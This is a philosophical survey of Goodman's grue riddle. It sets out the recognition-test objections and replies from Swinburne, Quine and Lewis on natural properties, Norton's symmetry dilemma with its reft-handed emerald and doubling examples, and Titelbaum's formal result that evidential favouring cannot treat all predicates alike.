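On the examination definition, an inner clock would not be enough for Mr. Grue to see grue. Suppose the two green stones in the table are physically identical. One is grue and the other is bleen because somebody looked at the first in 2029. Looking at a stone need not leave a mark on it, so there may be no difference between the stones for Mr. Grue to see. Martin's story makes it fairly easy to imagine someone who sees grue on the date definition, but it is much harder to imagine someone who sees grue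 as Goodman defined it.

*Prediction and predication* (1993) turns this into an objection to the symmetry argument. Goodman gave a positional definition of "green", but the paper argues that he needed a non-positional definition of "grue" to show that being positional is entirely relative to a language. It therefore considers whether we could define "grue" by pointing to a single sample, the way we can define "green", and argues that this is impossible.

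I would be easier to accept this if a single sample settled what "green" means.

Martin points out that before 2000, any leaf a parent pointed to while saying "green" was also grue. A child who took the word to mean grue would have used it exactly as everyone else did, so no lesson could have corrected her. Martin then considers a grue predicate dated to the start of 1995, which had already passed at the time of writing. When that date arrived, nobody reported that the grass had changed colour. Martin concludes that a preference for green over grue must be innate, since nobody could have learned it from examples.

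If that is right, one sample is enough to teach "green" because human learners are already inclined to carry on from it in the same way. This is good evidence that none of us is Mr. Grue. It doesn't show that a learner with other inclinations is impossible, or that his predictions would be unreasonable.

### From recognition to prediction

Richard Swinburne defended the recognition test against Goodman's claim that being qualitative is "an entirely relative matter". He argued that there are several clear and objective ways to separate qualitative predicates from the rest, depending on how narrowly we use the word "qualitative". One way relies on the fact that we can show that an object is green without showing what the date is, whether the object is grue or bleen. Swinburne could accept Goodman's definition of "green" in full, because we don't have to find out about t before calling a leaf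 green, even if a correct definition of "green" mentions t.

In *Projectible predicates* (1969), Swinburne gave a rule for applying the distinction to predictions. When two hypotheses have equal support from the observations so far but make conflicting predictions, we ought not to project a positional predicate in preference to a qualitative one. This is weaker than a ban on positional predicates, which would rule out some reasonable predictions. Suppose divers bring up fifty bowls from a wreck and all of them are Ming, meaning that they were made in China between 1368 and 1644. It is reasonable to expect that the next bowl will be Ming too, even though "Ming" refers to a date and a place. Swinburne's rule allows this prediction as long as no equally well supported qualitative hypothesis conflicts with it. The rule also fits Carnap's hesitation in 1947 about whether mixed predicates are ever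 projectible.

However, some predicates very like grue pass the recognition test. Olson mentions a dateless version of "grue" that applies to observed things if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Mr. Grue can apply it just by looking, because looking at a thing is observing it. Yet if all emeralds are grue in this sense, every emerald that nobody ever observes is blue.

Goodman's dateless S, which picks out marble 100 by its numeral, is another case. Anyone who can clearly see a marble and its numeral can tell whether the marble is S without knowing when or where anybody drew it.

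Needing to know a date therefore can't be the only thing wrong with predicates of this kind. *What is the New Riddle of Induction?* adopts a more general diagnosis from Blackburn. Someone who projects "grue" expects unexamined emeralds to differ from examined ones, and a justification of induction is meant to rule out expecting such differences without a reason. The diagnosis also covers the dateless cases, since projecting S means expecting marble 100 to differ from the others. The essay concludes that Goodman's riddle is Hume's old problem of why we may expect nature to be uniform.

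Goodman replies that people who project "green" also expect a difference, because they expect the emeralds examined before t to be grue and the rest to be bleen. The essay relies on the recognition test to show that only the difference in colour is real, and that may work for grue itself. But for S and for Olson's dateless "grue", Mr. Grue needs no more information than Mr. Green does, so the objector must find another reason to say that a change of colour is a real difference and a change of shmolor is not.

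## Later judgements on whether the symmetry reply succeeds

One possible reason for treating "green" and "grue" differently is that green things are alike in a way that grue things are not, whatever language anyone speaks. Philosophers who say this can accept all of Goodman's definitions, because their claim is about the things the words describe, not how the words are defined. W. V. Quine and David Lewis gave the best-known versions of this view.

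### Kinds and natural properties

Quine's proposal in "Natural Kinds", as Norton summarises it, is to rescue induction by limiting it to natural kind terms, which in our wider science include "green" but not "grue". Quine traced our grasp of kinds to an inborn sense of similarity. He presumes, in a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), that natural selection produced this sense insofar as it helps us predict things, and adds that science gradually replaces it with standards of its own. Titelbaum's *Not Enough There There* (2010) gives an example of why it needs replacing. "Odourless" might long have seemed to name a natural group, but the chemicals that humans can smell turn out to have almost nothing else in common.

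The appeal to natural selection doesn't settle the choice between green and grue. If the date in grue is 2100, ancestors who projected grue would have made the same predictions about everything they met as ancestors who projected green, and would have survived just as well. Their success is evidence for green over grue only if we already expect predictions based on green to keep succeeding after 2100.

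Quine was not troubled by circles of this sort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he denied that philosophers have any standpoint outside science from which to set its standards. That is a fair answer to the question of why we project green, but it is little help to someone who doubts that we should go on doing so.

Quine holds that we may project "green" because green things form a kind. Goodman was tempted to reverse this explanation and say that we count green things as a kind because "green" is projectible. *Natural Kinds and Projectible Predicates* quotes his suggestion that projectibility might give us a way to tell "genuine" kinds from artificial ones.

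Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) began by accepting the point of Goodman's argument about the card, the emerald and the sapphire. If any class of things counts as a property, properties in general can't explain why some things resemble each other. Lewis concluded that a small minority of properties must be special. Sharing these natural properties makes things alike, and they bear on what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees, and Lewis left open whether anything deeper explains it. Like Carnap's simple properties, natural properties do not depend on anyone's vocabulary, so the same emeralds would resemble each other even if everybody started speaking of grue and bleen.

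Lewis also had a reason to believe in natural properties that is independent of the grue problem. He took the laws of nature to be the regularities in the best system of truths, the one that best combines simplicity with information. But anyone can make a system look simple by coining a word. For example, if "F" applies to all and only the things in worlds where some thousand-page theory is true, then the sentence "everything is F" implies the whole theory. Lewis blocked this trick by requiring that the basic vocabulary of the best system refer only to perfectly natural properties. A philosopher who rejects natural properties needs another way to block it.

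A grue speaker will reply that grue is natural and green is not. The symmetry seems to allow this because, as Norton explains, she can match any relation of "sameness" that we define using green and blue with one defined using grue and bleen. Lewis has a good answer, which is that she is wrong if she means by "natural" what we mean, and hasn't contradicted us if she means something else. Two people can each insist that they are right without making truth relative to the speaker, and they can likewise disagree about what is natural without making naturalness relative.

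A grue speaker can give this answer too, so it doesn't show which of us is right. Titelbaum imagines Nigel, who speaks a language just like English but always in capitals, and who wants to know whether "GREEN" or "GRUE" names the more natural property. On Lewis's view, Nigel should see which word is easier to define in the terms of the best-supported scientific theory. But if natural properties determine what evidence supports, he can't tell which theory that is until he knows which properties are natural. Nor can he just trust the more established word. In the late eighteenth century "phlogiston" was more established than "oxygen", so chemists could not have learned which term named something real by checking which was more established. This is also a problem for anyone who treats entrenchment as a sign of naturalness, though Goodman did not.

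It is not clear that Lewis thought he had solved Goodman's riddle. Titelbaum finds it significant that Lewis often used green and grue as examples but never said that natural properties solve the problem of projection. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, presumes that Lewis did want to solve the riddle, and points out that in 1992 Lewis treated it as the same puzzle as one of Saul Kripke's. Kripke asked what makes it true that someone doing sums means addition rather than a rule that agrees with addition for small numbers but gives 5 for large ones. In 1983 Lewis had answered that the deviant rule is less natural, and that we should interpret people as having a bias toward believing that things are green rather than grue. But this is a claim about which beliefs to attribute to people, and it takes for granted that the bias is reasonable.

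Weatherson also doubts that the properties that make things alike are the ones we may project. Colours are easy to project, but they don't make things objectively very similar and aren't central to the laws of physics. Being an electron is highly natural, but Weatherson doubts that we could rationally project it without first knowing that it is natural. Weatherson therefore distinguishes the naturalness that matters in metaphysics from the naturalness that matters in induction, and sketches a rule for induction: a person may project a property without first showing that it is projectible, as long as it is natural in the inductive sense and she has no evidence against projecting it.

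Nigel would then no longer be reasoning in a circle, since he wouldn't have to identify the natural properties first. But "natural in the inductive sense" only means that it is rational to project the property. The rule lets us project green if green is projectible, and we still have no account of why it is.

### Norton's dilemma

In a 2006 *Synthese* article, Norton asked how much of the world the symmetry would have to cover. People knew long before Goodman that a pattern can continue in many ways. On Norton's reading, Goodman added an argument that no theory of induction could ever choose between the continuations, because any evidence for green would be equally good evidence for grue. Norton replied with a dilemma: either other facts break the symmetry or none do.

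Ordinarily, there are facts that favour green over grue. Gems of the same type generally share physical properties, including colour, but not grue-like properties. We can therefore infer from a sample of green emeralds that all emeralds are green, but we can't make the same inference with grue. Norton believes that all good inductive inferences depend on local facts like this one, and that no single rule of induction works everywhere.

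But we know only by induction that gems of one type share their colour. Suppose t is still to come. Every emerald examined so far has matched every other in colour, and because all were examined before t, they have matched in shmolor too. The same is true of sapphires. These observations therefore fit "gems of one type share their colour" and "gems of one type share their shmolor" equally well, and the second generalisation implies that emeralds not examined before t are blue. We could appeal to chemistry to explain why gems share their colour, but we also learned chemistry from things examined before t. Norton accepts that asking how we know about gems leads to further inductions in gemology and chemistry. He regards this as the old problem of induction and leaves it aside.

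Goodman's defender can then replace every term in science with a grue-like counterpart. No scientific fact will now break the symmetry, because each one has a counterpart in the other description. Norton answers that if two complete descriptions match sentence for sentence, they are probably two ways of describing the same facts. In Newton's theory, for example, adding the same constant to the gravitational potential at every point changes the numbers but not how the planets move, so physicists treat both sets of numbers as describing the same field.

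Two things can match in description and still differ in something the descriptions leave out. Two parallel flat surfaces, for example, have identical geometries but are distinct because they lie in different places in the surrounding space. If the descriptions cover all of science, any difference would have to lie in facts that science can't express.

### Reft-handed emeralds and a night of doubling

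Norton illustrates this with an invented world in which every emerald has the shape of a left hand, a right hand or a sphere. All the emeralds examined before t are right-handed. A thing is "reft-handed" if it is examined before t and right-handed, or not so examined and left-handed. ("Light-handed" is the reverse.) All the examined emeralds are therefore also reft-handed, and Goodman's riddle seems to arise again.

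In a single ordinary space, a glove breaks the symmetry. If it fits one right-handed emerald, it fits them all, whenever anyone examined them. If it fits a reft-handed emerald that somebody examined before t, it won't fit one that nobody examined until later. Norton therefore changes the world to get rid of the glove test:

1. Each emerald is in a space of its own, with no path to any other, so nobody can carry a glove or an emerald between them.
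2. The laws of physics are the same for mirror images, so no experiment picks out one hand as the right one.
3. An observer in each space whose emerald is handed decides arbitrarily which hand to call "right", and sends us a report. Norton simply stipulates that the reports reach us without revealing anything that would let us compare hands.

Suppose every report that arrives before t describes a right-handed emerald. Norton argues that this evidence supports both "all emeralds are right-handed" and "all emeralds are reft-handed", because they are the same claim. There is no fact about whether emeralds in separate spaces have the same handedness, so calling one of them "right-handed" means only that it is not a sphere. Both hypotheses therefore amount to "no emerald is a sphere".

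Norton's other example is an old puzzle about everything doubling in size overnight. If nothing else changed, we would notice, because sunlight would take twice as long to reach us. But if every process also took twice as long and every mass halved, the speed of light and Planck's constant would keep their values, and we could detect the change only through the law of gravity, which he sets aside. An emerald that reflected green light at 550 terahertz yesterday would reflect infrared light at 275 terahertz today, but it would look the same because our eyes and instruments would have changed to match. Norton concludes that only the units have really changed, much as an object can measure 1 in inches and 2.54 in centimetres. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are green before the doubling and infrared afterwards" are both true, each in its own description.

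Norton uses the doubling example as a substitute because he could not find a simple way to carry out Goodman's own exchange of green and blue throughout science. Still, the two examples make a convincing case that if a speaker has merely relabelled everything, there is nothing for a theory of induction to decide.

They don't help with a speaker who projects "grue" and expects the next new emerald after t to match a sapphire in colour. Her hypothesis describes a different world from ours, so only the first half of the dilemma applies, and there we have to rely on facts about gems that we learned by induction.

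This is less damaging to Norton because his conclusion is limited. He set out to show only that grue does not create a new problem for *every* theory of induction, and he concedes that it refutes the theory that some As being B confirms that all As are B, whatever predicate we put for B. Goodman rejected that theory too.

### Titelbaum's result

Titelbaum thinks the lesson of grue applies much more widely than Norton allows. Goodman examined only a few theories of his day before concluding that no test of form could pick out the projectible hypotheses. Titelbaum proved a general result and argued that it applies to any way of drawing conclusions from evidence, including informal judgement.

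Titelbaum shows that, under certain assumptions, the relation of evidence favouring one hypothesis over another can't treat all properties alike. The proof assumes that this relation depends only on the evidence and the two hypotheses, not on who is judging, and that the same evidence can't favour each of two hypotheses over the other. It also assumes that evidence sometimes favours one hypothesis even though logic alone doesn't settle the matter, since otherwise we could never learn anything from experience beyond what our evidence entails. Finally, it assumes that we never run out of new, logically independent properties to name.

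One of his examples shows how the proof works. Somebody shakes an urn of balls numbered 1 to 10 and draws one, and we learn that its number is from 1 to 5. This seems to favour "the number is odd" over "the number is from 4 to 7", because three of the five remaining numbers are odd and only two are in the second range. Now suppose that somebody also tosses a coin, and split the case of ball 4 in two. We can then pair off the cases in which only one of the hypotheses is true:

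| Odd, but not from 4 to 7 | From 4 to 7, but not odd | Consistent with the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, with heads | Yes |
| 3 | 4, with tails | Yes |
| 9 | 6 | No |

The other numbers make both hypotheses true (5 and 7) or neither (2, 8 and 10), so we can leave them alone. We invent a language with one predicate for the cases in the first column, another for those in the second, and others for the rows. If we swap the first two predicates throughout, "odd" and "from 4 to 7" change places, and the evidence stays the same. Anyone who treats the two predicates alike can't say that the evidence favours either hypothesis.

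Titelbaum wants us to notice that the evidence rules out the balls from 6 to 10 but doesn't tell us how to weigh the cases that are left. The natural protest is that this language is perverse because it treats "4, with heads" as a case on a par with "1". That protest relies on a preference for whole numbers as the units, which we bring to the evidence rather than get from it.

Titelbaum's result covers only formal languages that have names and predicates but no way to say "all" or "some". These languages can express "the next emerald is grue" but not Goodman's "all emeralds are grue". They also can't express that two colours are similar, which is the kind of evidence a follower of Quine might want to use. Titelbaum considers this the best objection to the result. He replies that it would be strange if evidence could favour one simple prediction over another only for creatures capable of more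 complicated thoughts.

If the result holds, then the objector was right that we need to favour "green" before we can learn from green emeralds. The evidence can't give us this preference, because we need the preference to interpret the evidence. Titelbaum argues that the result still holds if we add further statements in the same observational language as the evidence, which challenges the first half of Norton's dilemma. Even if we add the fact that gems share their colour, we still need a prior reason to treat colours differently from shmolors.

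Titelbaum doesn't rule out that we know by reason alone which properties are special, but he finds it hard to believe, partly because the obvious rules fail. A ban on logically complex predicates would exclude "bilaterally symmetrical", which we can define as having a fin on the left if and only if there is one on the right. A ban on predicates that treat times or places differently would have excluded Aristotle's physics, in which the natural motion of lifeless things is straight below the Moon and circular above it. Newton and others had to *discover* that the same laws apply everywhere. Titelbaum adds that "at home" referred to three different places in turn while he was a graduate student, yet it was still safe to predict that he would be at home at the end of the day.

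Another option is to hold that some properties are in fact special, and that evidence favours hypotheses accordingly, even if nobody can tell when it does. Titelbaum objects with the story of Roxy, a chemist of Lavoisier's time whose evidence is evenly balanced between phlogiston and oxygen. She imagines an experiment and predicts the result that the oxygen theory implies. On this view, her prediction is justified because oxygen is a natural kind, though she doesn't know that it is justified. She does the same for many more imaginary experiments, then concludes that the oxygen theory is true because it gets all the results right, even though she has not carried out any of the experiments.

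Titelbaum prefers to say that evidence favours a hypothesis only relative to some feature of the people judging, such as their language, society or initial degrees of belief. This fits Goodman's theory of entrenchment, which relies on a community's record of past predictions. The drawback is that two people with the same evidence can reasonably expect different things. If a community had always projected "grue", its members might have as much right to expect blue emeralds as we have to expect green ones.
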